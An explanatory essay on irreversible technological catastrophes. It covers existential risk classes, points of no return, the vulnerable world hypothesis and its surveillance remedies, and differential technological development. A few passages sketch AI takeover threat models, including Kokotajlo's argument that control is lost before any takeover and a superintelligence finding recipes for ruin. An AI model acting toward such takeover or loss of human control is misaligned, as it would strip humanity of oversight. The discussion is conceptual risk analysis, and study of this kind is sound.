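# Irreversible catastrophes from advanced technology and how to identify them in advance

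## What makes a technological path irreversible

An irreversible technological catastrophe is a disaster that a technology causes and nobody can then stop or repair. Human extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent tyranny would also qualify. People have feared such catastrophes since at least the invention of nuclear weapons, and the fear now extends to particle physics, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. A technological path is irreversible if, once it has begun, people cannot halt or undo it by any means then available. The practical difficulty is recognising such a path before anyone starts down it.

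Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought humanity was nearing a transition driven largely by two technologies, molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence. Molecular nanotechnology means proposed machines that would build objects with atomic precision, possibly including copies of themselves. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Bostrom thought it was most important in such a transition to know where the pitfalls are, meaning "the ways in which things could go terminally wrong".

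A harm is "terminal", in the technical sense used here, if it kills its victims or permanently cripples them, so that they can never live the sort of life they hoped for. A harm is endurable, however large, if its victims can recover from it or find ways to live with the results. Terminal harms can affect a single person, as a life sentence does, or a whole people, as a genocide does. Bostrom counts a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as endurable global harms because humanity could eventually recover. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

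The second half of that definition lets in a good deal besides extinction, and Bostrom sorts the possibilities into four classes.

- A *bang* is sudden extinction, by accident or design. Someone might deliberately release self-copying nanomachines that consume the biosphere.
- In a *crunch*, people survive but never reach "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of greatly enhanced minds and bodies. Civilisation might collapse, for instance, and fail to rise again because earlier generations had used up the easily mined coal, oil and metals.
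- In a *shriek*, such a society does arise but realises only a sliver of what was possible and desirable, perhaps because the few people who controlled the first superintelligence fixed their own values on the world.
- In a *whimper*, an advanced civilisation drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until almost nothing people care about is left. Competition among fast-copying digital minds could do this if it rewarded only those that spent nothing on play or anything else unproductive.

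This scheme depends on a particular view of what the future is for. A contented world that never enhanced itself would count as a disaster, and Bostrom admits that nobody can identify a shriek without first deciding what is desirable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) names three endpoints that don't depend on posthumanity: extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses both its influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it, possibly while living in comfort. Both schemes need a separate argument for permanence, because evidence that a technology could cause terrible disruption is not evidence that the disruption would last.

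### Discovery, release and outcome

People use "irreversible" to describe three different things. The first is a discovery, since people cannot simply unlearn what they know. The second is the release of something that spreads or copies itself. The third is an outcome, either extinction or lock-in, which is a state of society that keeps itself in place indefinitely. People often switch between these meanings when they argue about dangerous technology, though each needs different evidence.

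Discoveries are less permanent than the saying "you can't uninvent the bomb" implies. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that building a warhead takes skills that people learn only from each other or through long practice, not from textbooks. If design work stopped and no new generation learned these skills, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by the same researchers, gives the history. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and the project was Stalin's top priority, but they still needed four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had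 taken to make the original. Britain was also slow, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

Missing skill explains only part of the four-year Soviet delay, because the Soviets also had to make plutonium in a country wrecked by war. The Nth Country Experiment, a secret project at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, is also contrary evidence. Livermore chose three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources alone. They succeeded, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates. They produced only a design, but Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. This evidence suggests that discoveries are reversible by degrees, because working ability decays with disuse even though the written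 knowledge stays. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that disarmament becomes harder to undo as the network of materials, skills and institutions breaks down. A technology that needed little craft and no rare materials would be much harder to reverse in this way. Bostrom expected nanotechnology to be such a technology, since it would need neither scarce isotopes nor large, conspicuous factories.

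Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, is harder to reverse because anyone can download them. Hosting sites can later remove the file, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall existing copies or force their owners to install a fix. People who download the file need hardware, but they get the model's abilities without having to relearn the skills used to train it. The need to relearn such skills slowed the Soviet bomb, but it is hardly an obstacle here. The effects also reach beyond the country that allowed the release, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats misuse of such models as a shared international interest.

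Living things can copy themselves without help, so releasing them can be hard to reverse. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Nobody has made one, and the first would probably be too fragile to live outside a laboratory. But Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, expect that hardier versions could evade most of the viruses, predators and immune defences that keep ordinary bacteria in check, because those work by fitting molecules of the usual handedness. Many escaped populations might die out, but one that took hold would be close to impossible to remove.

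An irreversible release does not always lead to an irreversible outcome. A published model with modest abilities cannot be recalled, but it may be no more than a nuisance. Lock-in may not require a release at all. Bostrom, for example, imagined a world government that used surveillance to make itself immune to revolt. Showing that an outcome is irreversible requires explaining why survival, adaptation and repair would all fail. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this is hard to do for extinction, because people live in widely scattered places and very different circumstances.

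### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can prevent a catastrophe, and it can pass without anyone noticing. In August 1996 the American chemist Karen Wetterhahn spilled a drop or so of dimethylmercury on her gloved hand. Later tests showed that the liquid would have passed through the latex and begun to enter her skin within 15 seconds, according to the University of Bristol. She noticed definite symptoms only in January 1997. By the time anyone knew she needed treatment, it could not save her, and she died less than a year after the spill.

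The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* causes a lethal disease in frogs and other amphibians. Biologists first described it in 1998, from dead frogs collected in Australia and Panama a few years before, according to the review *Major Emerging Fungal Diseases of Reptiles and Amphibians*. They later learned from museum specimens that it had been in the United States since 1888. It seems to have done little harm for decades, until the trade in live animals, especially bullfrogs and African clawed frogs, most likely carried it around the world. *Ecophysiological Suitability of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Mexico* reports that the fungus has affected more than 500 species and that at least 90 populations are presumed lost. Its spread became unstoppable at some point between the first shipments and the first diagnosis, but nobody can name the year, even in hindsight.

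Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* argues that the date that matters for planning is the day when people who want to reduce the danger from AI lose the ability to do so, which might come years before any machine holds political power. Suppose a laboratory has safely confined a highly capable system, but nobody knows how to give such a system acceptable goals. Rival developers will soon build and deploy their own, there is no time to persuade them not to, and the only thing that could oppose their systems is another system just as untrustworthy. It may already be too late to reduce the danger, even though no harm has yet occurred.

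A point of no return depends on the available remedies as well as the hazard. With an effective antidote, Wetterhahn's would have come months after her exposure instead of seconds. Kokotajlo allows that a point of no return may not be a single moment, since influence can be lost gradually over years. Anyone trying to locate one in advance therefore has to forecast both how the danger will develop and what people will be able to do about it.

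### When there is no second attempt

Engineers usually make things safe by studying failures. Aircraft, for example, are reliable today largely because investigators studied a century of crashes. Bostrom argues that this reactive method of waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work for existential risks. Extinction would leave nobody to apply the lesson, and after lock-in people may understand the mistake but have no power to correct it. Human habits and institutions for handling danger developed in response to epidemics, wars and industrial accidents, all of which left survivors, so there is little reason to expect them to suit a disaster that kills everyone.

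Researchers cannot learn from an irreversible catastrophe after it happens, but they have other sources of evidence. Bostrom grants that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the odds of large ones, though most of the gravest risks have no milder version on record. Researchers can also study the parts of a danger without assembling the whole. Cooper and Sweere base their assessment on decades of experiments with mirror-image molecules, which do not require a mirror cell. But evidence about the parts may not show that the whole catastrophe could happen. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each link, from first failure to spread to failed recovery, must be supported separately, because evidence for one does not carry over to the rest. Humanity's long survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because only a species that has survived can examine its record.

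People who act before the evidence is in will sometimes act on dangers that don't exist. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, yet Bostrom counts it as the first existential risk that humans made. Similarly, a person who walks across a frozen lake without knowing how thick the ice is takes a risk, even if the ice turns out to be a metre thick. Decisions have to rest on what people know at the time, so research can reduce a risk in this sense without changing anything physical. But the fact that someone can imagine a disaster is not always enough reason to block a technology. Bostrom asks for the best current estimate of the probability, and warns that stronger versions of the precautionary principle, such as fixed rules about the burden of proof, easily become simplistic.

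### The arithmetic of repeated risk

A small risk can be tolerable once and ruinous as a habit. Suppose humanity takes *n* steps, each with an independent probability *p* of ending in disaster. The chance of getting through one step is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through them all is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each step carries a 1% risk of a terminal accident, the chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it drops below 50% at step 69. A 90% chance of surviving all 100 would require a risk of only about 0.1% per step. The first terminal accident ends the series, whereas the same risk of an endurable accident only determines how many to expect.

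The formula assumes that *p* is constant. Under a constant risk, however small, the chance of survival falls toward zero as the steps continue, but it stays above zero if the risk shrinks fast enough. For example, if the risk began at 1% and halved with every step, the chance of surviving an endless series would be about 98%.

It also assumes that the steps are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose a physics experiment has a 1% chance of being deadly because of some unknown law of nature. If the law is real, the first run kills everyone, and if it isn't, no run ever will. The chance of surviving 100 runs is therefore 99%, not the 37% that independence would imply. A shared cause improves the odds in this case, but it makes safeguards less reliable. Three barriers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together only one time in a thousand if they are independent, but one time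 in ten if a single flaw defeats all three. Sienicki and Sienicki raise this concern about institutions that come to rely on the same AI models and infrastructure, where failures that would once have stayed isolated can happen together. Steps can also change one another, as when one state's new weapon provokes a rival to rush to build a worse one.

Most of the disagreement about irreversible technology concerns how large *p* is and what, if anything, would lower it. Some hold that the world is vulnerable by default. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and on this view humanity will eventually draw one that devastates civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Advocates of differential technological development think the order of inventions matters most, and want protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones. Supporters of relinquishment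 would leave certain technologies unbuilt. Others fear that irreversible harm will build up gradually, through dependence and lost control, rather than in a single fatal step. Still others trust societies to notice problems and correct them in time.

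## The view that the world is vulnerable by default

Humanity may one day invent something that ruins it by default, meaning unless governments can watch and restrain people far more closely than they do now. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the fullest argument for this view. It compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees little sign that people have been careful about what they invent.

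### Easy nukes

Bostrom illustrates a black ball by changing one fact about physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

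Szilard would want to keep this secret. But he couldn't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Suppose that he and Albert Einstein convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics. The dismissed physicists would wonder why, some would work it out, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and enforce the ban with informants, house raids and on-the-spot executions. They would still miss enough material for nihilists, extortionists and curious people to destroy many more cities.

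That is the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb from what is left. This path is irreversible because any recovery would bring back the weapon once the survivors' descendants learned to make glass and generators again.

Nuclear weapons are hard to make mainly because the nuclear material is scarce, and nobody in 1933 could have known that this obstacle would exist. The energy itself is cheap. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000.

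Nielsen, a physicist, uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for instructions that are simple, easy to follow, immensely destructive and impossible to control effectively. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and a surface of magnesium sand, each grain sealed in a thin inert coat. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to pull oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Anyone who learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the ground alight, and the fire would sustain itself as it spread. Nielsen has run only basic checks on the chemistry. If it holds, a civilisation could exist for a long time without any reason to suspect that a recipe for ruin was within its reach, though the example doesn't show how likely this is on Earth.

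### The hypothesis and its threshold

In its simplest form, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is his name for the present world order, and it has three features:

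- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests pull the other way.
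- People and states have widely varied motives. Many act largely for money, power, status or convenience, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation here means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, now about 1.2 billion, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. World GDP fell by perhaps 15% in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. The threshold is still far below extinction. Bostrom chose it to identify disasters bad enough to justify drastic changes in government. He thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if that were necessary to prevent the occasional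 destruction of whole regions. He mentions a stronger version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but mostly leaves it aside, so evidence for the ordinary version is not in itself evidence of an irreversible catastrophe.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation isn't necessarily doomed, because vulnerabilities can later close. For example, the danger from easy nukes would end if someone found an affordable defence.

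The urn picture also makes disaster look more certain than it is. Bostrom writes that if there is a black ball and research continues, people will eventually draw it. That would follow if they were going to empty the urn. But Nielsen (2026) points out in *Which Future?* that the number of possible technologies grows exponentially as they become more complex, so people will never invent more than a tiny fraction of them. A black ball could therefore stay in the urn forever. Whether anyone draws it depends on how close that technology is to things people want for other reasons.

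### Who would cause the devastation, and why

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types. In Type 1, which easy nukes illustrate, individuals or small groups from the apocalyptic residual do the damage, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. No single attacker needs to be able to destroy civilisation, because hundreds of people who each destroyed one city would be enough, even without coordinating. If each attack does more harm, the world can be vulnerable even when attacks are harder to carry out. If five semi-skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that somebody would destroy civilisation within a few years. He notes that both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear and biological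 weapons.

In a Type 2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do it, even without unusual motives. The example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each superpower could expect enough of its weapons to survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate, largely because missile submarines were so hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first would have survived more or less intact. Each side would have known that the other knew this, and fear alone could have started a war. This may be less hypothetical than it sounds, since Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

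The same type covers gambles that rivals pressure each other into taking. Suppose the leaders of the American bomb project had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first.

In Type 2b, a great many people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience. Bostrom's example is a worse version of global warming. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, emissions expected to cause 3°C of warming might have caused 15 or 20°C. No single driver or farmer could cause the disaster, and none would have much reason to stop emitting.

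In a Type 0 accident, competent people with good intentions use a technology after normal scrutiny, and a hidden property of nature destroys them. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists consider this outcome negligibly likely, but their analysis could have a flaw like the one that led scientists to underestimate the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb in 1954. A case counts as Type 0 only if the people involved would be willing to proceed even when fully coordinated. If they take the risk only because of rivalry, the case belongs under Type 2a.

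### Two weak remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable: restrict technology, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. He thinks the first two can help but are not enough on their own.

Stopping technological development altogether would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour avoiding particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and trying to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. But better timing can't fix a vulnerability where attack keeps its advantage over defence even after both have matured.

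Changing motives is most promising for Type 2a, where friendlier attitudes in a handful of states would make a large difference. A first-strike advantage would matter little between states as friendly as Finland and Sweden. Changing motives is less promising for Type 2b. If an act saves each person a fraction of their annual income, but civilisation collapses when half the world does it, Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% might tempt that many people. Even if people became twice as altruistic and the threshold rose to 2%, this would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between the old and new thresholds.

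For Type 1, Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%. The reason is that nobody knows how many attackers a future black ball would require. Let *N* be the number of people in the residual and *K* the number needed to devastate civilisation, so that disaster follows if *N* is at least *K*. Bostrom suggests a prior for *K* that is roughly uniform on a logarithmic scale. On such a prior, *K* is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. If the possible values run from 1 to some maximum *M* that is larger than *N*, the probability of disaster is

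log *N* / log *M*.

Halving *N* takes log 2 off the top of this fraction, so the risk falls by the proportion

log 2 / log *N*.

In base 10, log 2 is about 0.3. The risk falls by 10% if the residual contains 1,000 people (log *N* = 3) and by 5% if it contains a million (log *N* = 6).

The result could be even worse, because the formula assumes that *K* might be larger than *N*. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would now be over 8,000 people. If a weapon let each of them kill a million others, about 1,200 attackers would reach the 15% threshold. Halving the residual would still leave more than three times that number, and a programme to change their minds would have to succeed with about 85% of them to prevent devastation. Motives matter more in the first years of a technology, when perhaps only a few laboratory specialists can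 use it and employers can screen them.

### Policing, governance and the High-tech Panopticon

The two remaining remedies correspond to the two gaps in the semi-anarchic condition. Preventive policing is mainly for Type 1, because the threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Global governance is mainly for Type 2, where states are the problem or won't all agree to regulate their citizens. Some dangers would need both. If one person could cause a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its population would put everyone else at risk. Bostrom concludes that the two together would stabilise most vulnerabilities. Type 0 is an exception, since by definition even a perfectly coordinated world would go ahead with the fatal experiment.

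To show what preventive policing might involve, Bostrom describes a deliberately Orwellian system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or a police unit. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers for abuse.

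Bostrom writes that the world could monitor everybody for less than 1% of its GDP if monitoring cost about $140 per person per year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. World GDP that year was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share would have been about 1.2%. The claim was true only at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. By that measure, world GDP was roughly $135 trillion and the share about 0.8%. Growth and inflation have since lowered the share at market rates to about 1%.

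The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and whether it would be enough depends largely on how often the software raises a false alarm. If it flagged each wearer once a day and an officer spent five minutes on every alert, each wearer would take up about 30 hours of work a year. Even if the whole $140 went to wages, it would pay less than $5 an hour. With one alert a year the labour would cost very little, but software that rarely raises an alarm is more likely to miss a real plot. Bostrom thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many forms of crime.

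Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build a surveillance network after a black ball appears. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that they might be annihilated, yet the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms and achieved only limited disarmament. A surveillance network would take many years to build, whereas a blogger could publish a dangerous use of a biology paper about a week after the paper appears. He therefore considers building the network in advance and leaving it mostly switched off.

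### The danger of permanent tyranny

Bostrom acknowledges that these remedies could go badly wrong. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government would be a single point of failure, since a bad one might never allow the experiments that would reveal something better. This lock-in is a problem for his choice of threshold, because humanity could probably recover from the loss of 15% of its people, but a stable global tyranny might last indefinitely. A system built to prevent devastation could thus replace a recoverable disaster with a permanent one. The case for the Panopticon is much weaker unless the black ball would cause extinction, or the devastation would recur whenever civilisation recovered, as it would with easy nukes.

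Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a cruder one that a frightened government would rush through after an attack. Engineers could also design the system to require the consent of several independent parties before each use and to show officials only what they needed. He thinks some extra risk of tyranny might still be worth accepting. But he offers no overall verdict, and says only that the hypothesis is one reason for stronger policing and governance, to be weighed against others.

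Nielsen would like surveillance to be "provably beneficial", with very strong guarantees that it protects liberty while detecting catastrophic threats. Parts of this look feasible. He mentions homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, as a way to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Similar methods could let inspectors verify a nuclear warhead without learning its design. But these are narrow tasks with well-defined things to look for, and he says nobody yet knows how to make a whole surveillance system safe in this way.

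Other critics object more to the proposal's politics than to its engineering. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that people who study existential risk need to account for the dangers of exceptional measures to prevent catastrophe. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, develop this worry in a response to the international relations scholar Nathan Sears. In 2020 Sears proposed a policy of "existential security", which would protect humankind as a whole, as national security protects a state. He drew on the theory that leaders make emergency measures seem legitimate when they successfully present something as a threat to survival. Sears thought that presenting extinction risks this way could give them the urgency they deserve.

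Hobson and Corry fear that a government that treats risks as threats could justify emergency powers everywhere and without end. A threat such as an approaching army is specific, and the emergency ends when the army leaves, but a risk is only a possibility of future harm. They also ask who would speak for "humanity", given that empires have often claimed to act for civilisation while excluding or killing the people they called savages. They expect that a global security elite would in practice act for the states that are already powerful. Bostrom gives little reason to dismiss this concern, because he allows that one dominant superpower could impose the necessary governance on everyone else.

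In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković thinks that Hobson and Corry have misread Bostrom's proposal. He argues that the measures become more oppressive only in proportion to the threat, so nobody would need a Panopticon unless the world turned out to be very unlucky. This is fair to Bostrom's intentions, but it fits badly with Bostrom's point that the system has to exist before the danger is visible. Governments would then have to build it without knowing whether the threat is large enough to justify it.

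### The Ye Wenjie effect

Ćirković's own objection is that surveillance might create the people it is meant to catch. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade. Years later, at a secret radio base, she receives a warning from another planet not to reply, and replies anyway, inviting its inhabitants to invade.

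Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy everything. If so, creeping surveillance could start a vicious circle in which more control produces more such people, whose existence then justifies more control. He recommends work on deradicalisation and on limiting totalitarian movements, and a map of possible technologies to show where the black balls lie.

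The evidence for the effect is thin, consisting of a novel and scholarship on the nihilism of totalitarian movements. Even in the novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire whose radicalism comes from ecology. Aum Shinrikyo also arose in a democracy, Japan. Ćirković could answer that the cult was totalitarian, since he applies the word to ideologies as well as regimes, but such a broad definition makes the claim hard to test.

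Bostrom's logarithmic prior also weakens both halves of the argument. If halving the residual removes only 5 or 10% of the Type-1 risk, doubling it adds about as much. A backlash would have to make the residual many times larger to outweigh the benefit of a working surveillance system. Ćirković's remedy has the same weakness, though he thinks even a partial reduction would buy time, and his remedy carries none of the Panopticon's risk of tyranny.

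### A world without a villain

Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* adds a fifth kind of vulnerability, which requires no black ball. White and grey balls could accumulate until civilisation depends on so many linked systems that an ordinary shock brings it down. If a system fails when any one part fails, small risks compound across the parts as they do over repeated steps, so the whole is far more likely to fail than any single part. Real systems have backups, but the backups often share a hidden weakness. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down.

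Manheim argues that a company will spend less on reliability than society would want, because it can lose no more than everything it has, however much its failure harms others. Moderate spending can even make matters worse, because it reduces the small failures that serve as warnings while the system grows more complicated.

The step from frequent failures to total collapse needs more support. Manheim lists the conditions: people can't go back to simpler systems, complexity outgrows their ability to repair it before something fails, and failures either spread or happen at the same time. He grants that his hypothesis would be wrong if new technology favoured robustness, or if engineers became good at finding weak points in advance. Computer networks are already fairly resilient because their designers planned for faults. But if he is right, a Panopticon would be of little use, because nobody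 would be plotting the collapse. Global governance, limits on technology and direct investment in resilience could still help.

### How vulnerable is the world?

The vulnerable world hypothesis seems very hard to test because it concerns all the technologies that people might reach. Nielsen observes that it matters most before the decisive evidence exists. He also thinks people's views on it depend heavily on their training. Physicists and biologists have repeatedly seen simple rules produce shocking results, while an economist may have no such experience. Nielsen finds it very likely that a superintelligence would discover recipes for ruin, because it could search for them ten or a hundred times faster than people have. He admits that this is an intuition, and other equally well-informed people don't share it.

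In 2026 Nielsen proposed asking how vulnerable the world is, instead of whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous slaughter but couldn't threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He argues that bioengineering now lets smaller actors cause world-changing destruction for much less money. The question of how vulnerable the world is can be partly answered by estimating how many groups could carry out a given attack and how much it would cost them.

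This view also treats vulnerability as something that people can reduce. Nielsen's "vulnerable world problem" is how to develop ideas and institutions that let people explore technology without a civilisation-scale catastrophe. His model is fire safety. Societies rely on fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades, rather than trying to make matches that can't burn down a house. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on such protection. That is over a quarter of what the Panopticon would cost for the entire world, so cost alone doesn't rule out defences on this scale. Fire is an easier case, however, because even a very bad fire burns itself out locally and leaves survivors who can improve the building code. A pathogen that spread worldwide before anyone had built defences against it might leave no chance to build them afterwards.

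## The view that the order of inventions matters most

A new pathogen is much less dangerous to a world that already has broad vaccines, clean indoor air and early warning than to one that has to invent them during the outbreak. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a policy based on this idea, called differential technological development, under which people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, this would mean favouring vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors over anything that would help someone make or spread a biological weapon.

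Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that the followers of Mo Zi, a philosopher of China's Warring States period, made one of the earliest attempts to apply this idea. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also taught defensive warfare and helped besieged cities, hoping to make aggression impractical.

### Why the order matters even if everything gets built

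Bostrom thought nobody could reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needed no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, because a few illegal producers do limited harm, but a single breach of a ban on self-copying machines that could consume the biosphere could be terminal. He therefore proposed trying to influence when technologies are developed. In a 2019 passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom adds that timing would matter even if people were certain to develop every possible technology.

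If a terrible weapon becomes possible in 2050 and a defence against it in 2060, the world has no protection for ten years. If funders speed up the defence by fifteen years, the gap disappears, although people end up with the same two inventions. A late defence against most harms still prevents later damage, but a defence against an irreversible catastrophe may be worthless if it arrives a year late.

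Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. House locks don't stop a determined burglar, but they are still worth having. Even without a direct ban, public opposition seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. Restricting a single supplier's sales can also sometimes hold a technology back for years. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has pressed it since 2018 to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's advantage was surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks doing so might take well over a decade. That would be long enough to build a good deal of protection, though few dangerous technologies depend on one company.

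### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom's most surprising use of the principle was to argue that people should try to get superintelligence before molecular nanotechnology. His reasoning can be set out in five premises:

1. Humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whatever else it does.
2. Destructive nanotechnology looks considerably easier to build than a defence against it, so there will probably be a vulnerable period between the two.
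3. A superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology so much that the vulnerable period would be shorter. It could also advise on policy.
4. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. Bostrom allows an exception if the safest route to superintelligence is to copy human brains into computers, which nanotechnology would make much easier.
5. Superintelligence would not be much more dangerous for arriving early. Bostrom doesn't say this, but his conclusion depends on it.

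Suppose, for illustration, that each technology carries a 10% risk of extinction if people face it without help from the other. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If superintelligence comes first and cuts the nanotechnology risk to 2%, the chance is 0.9 × 0.98, or about 88%. But if hurrying to build superintelligence first raised its risk above about 17%, the chance of surviving both would be lower than if nanotechnology came first.

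Nielsen disputes that superintelligence would make the vulnerable period safer. If it helped attackers more than defenders, he writes, it would make the situation worse. Even helping both equally might not make the period safer. If a superintelligence made all research ten times faster, a ten-year gap between a weapon and the defence against it would shrink to one year, but this would help little if attackers could also do ten years' work in that year.

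Critics also dispute the other premises. Supporters of relinquishment deny that humanity has to build superintelligence at all. Many AI researchers think an early superintelligence would be much more dangerous than a later one, because nobody yet knows how to give such a system acceptable goals. Nobody has built the replicating machines that Bostrom feared and that were supposed to justify hurrying. Meanwhile, AI has advanced very quickly, so superintelligence may well come first without any special effort. If a superintelligence then invented the replicators, that danger would arrive sooner than it otherwise would have.

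Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. He wonders whether such judgements just reflect the danger people are discussing at the time, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and is AI now. Yet he finds it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop defences in time, a prospect he calls unsettling.

### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks, which hurrying affects differently. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. The longer humanity stays on one planet without good defences, the more likely it is that an asteroid or a natural pandemic will strike. A step risk comes from making a transition and ends with it. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and crossing it twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

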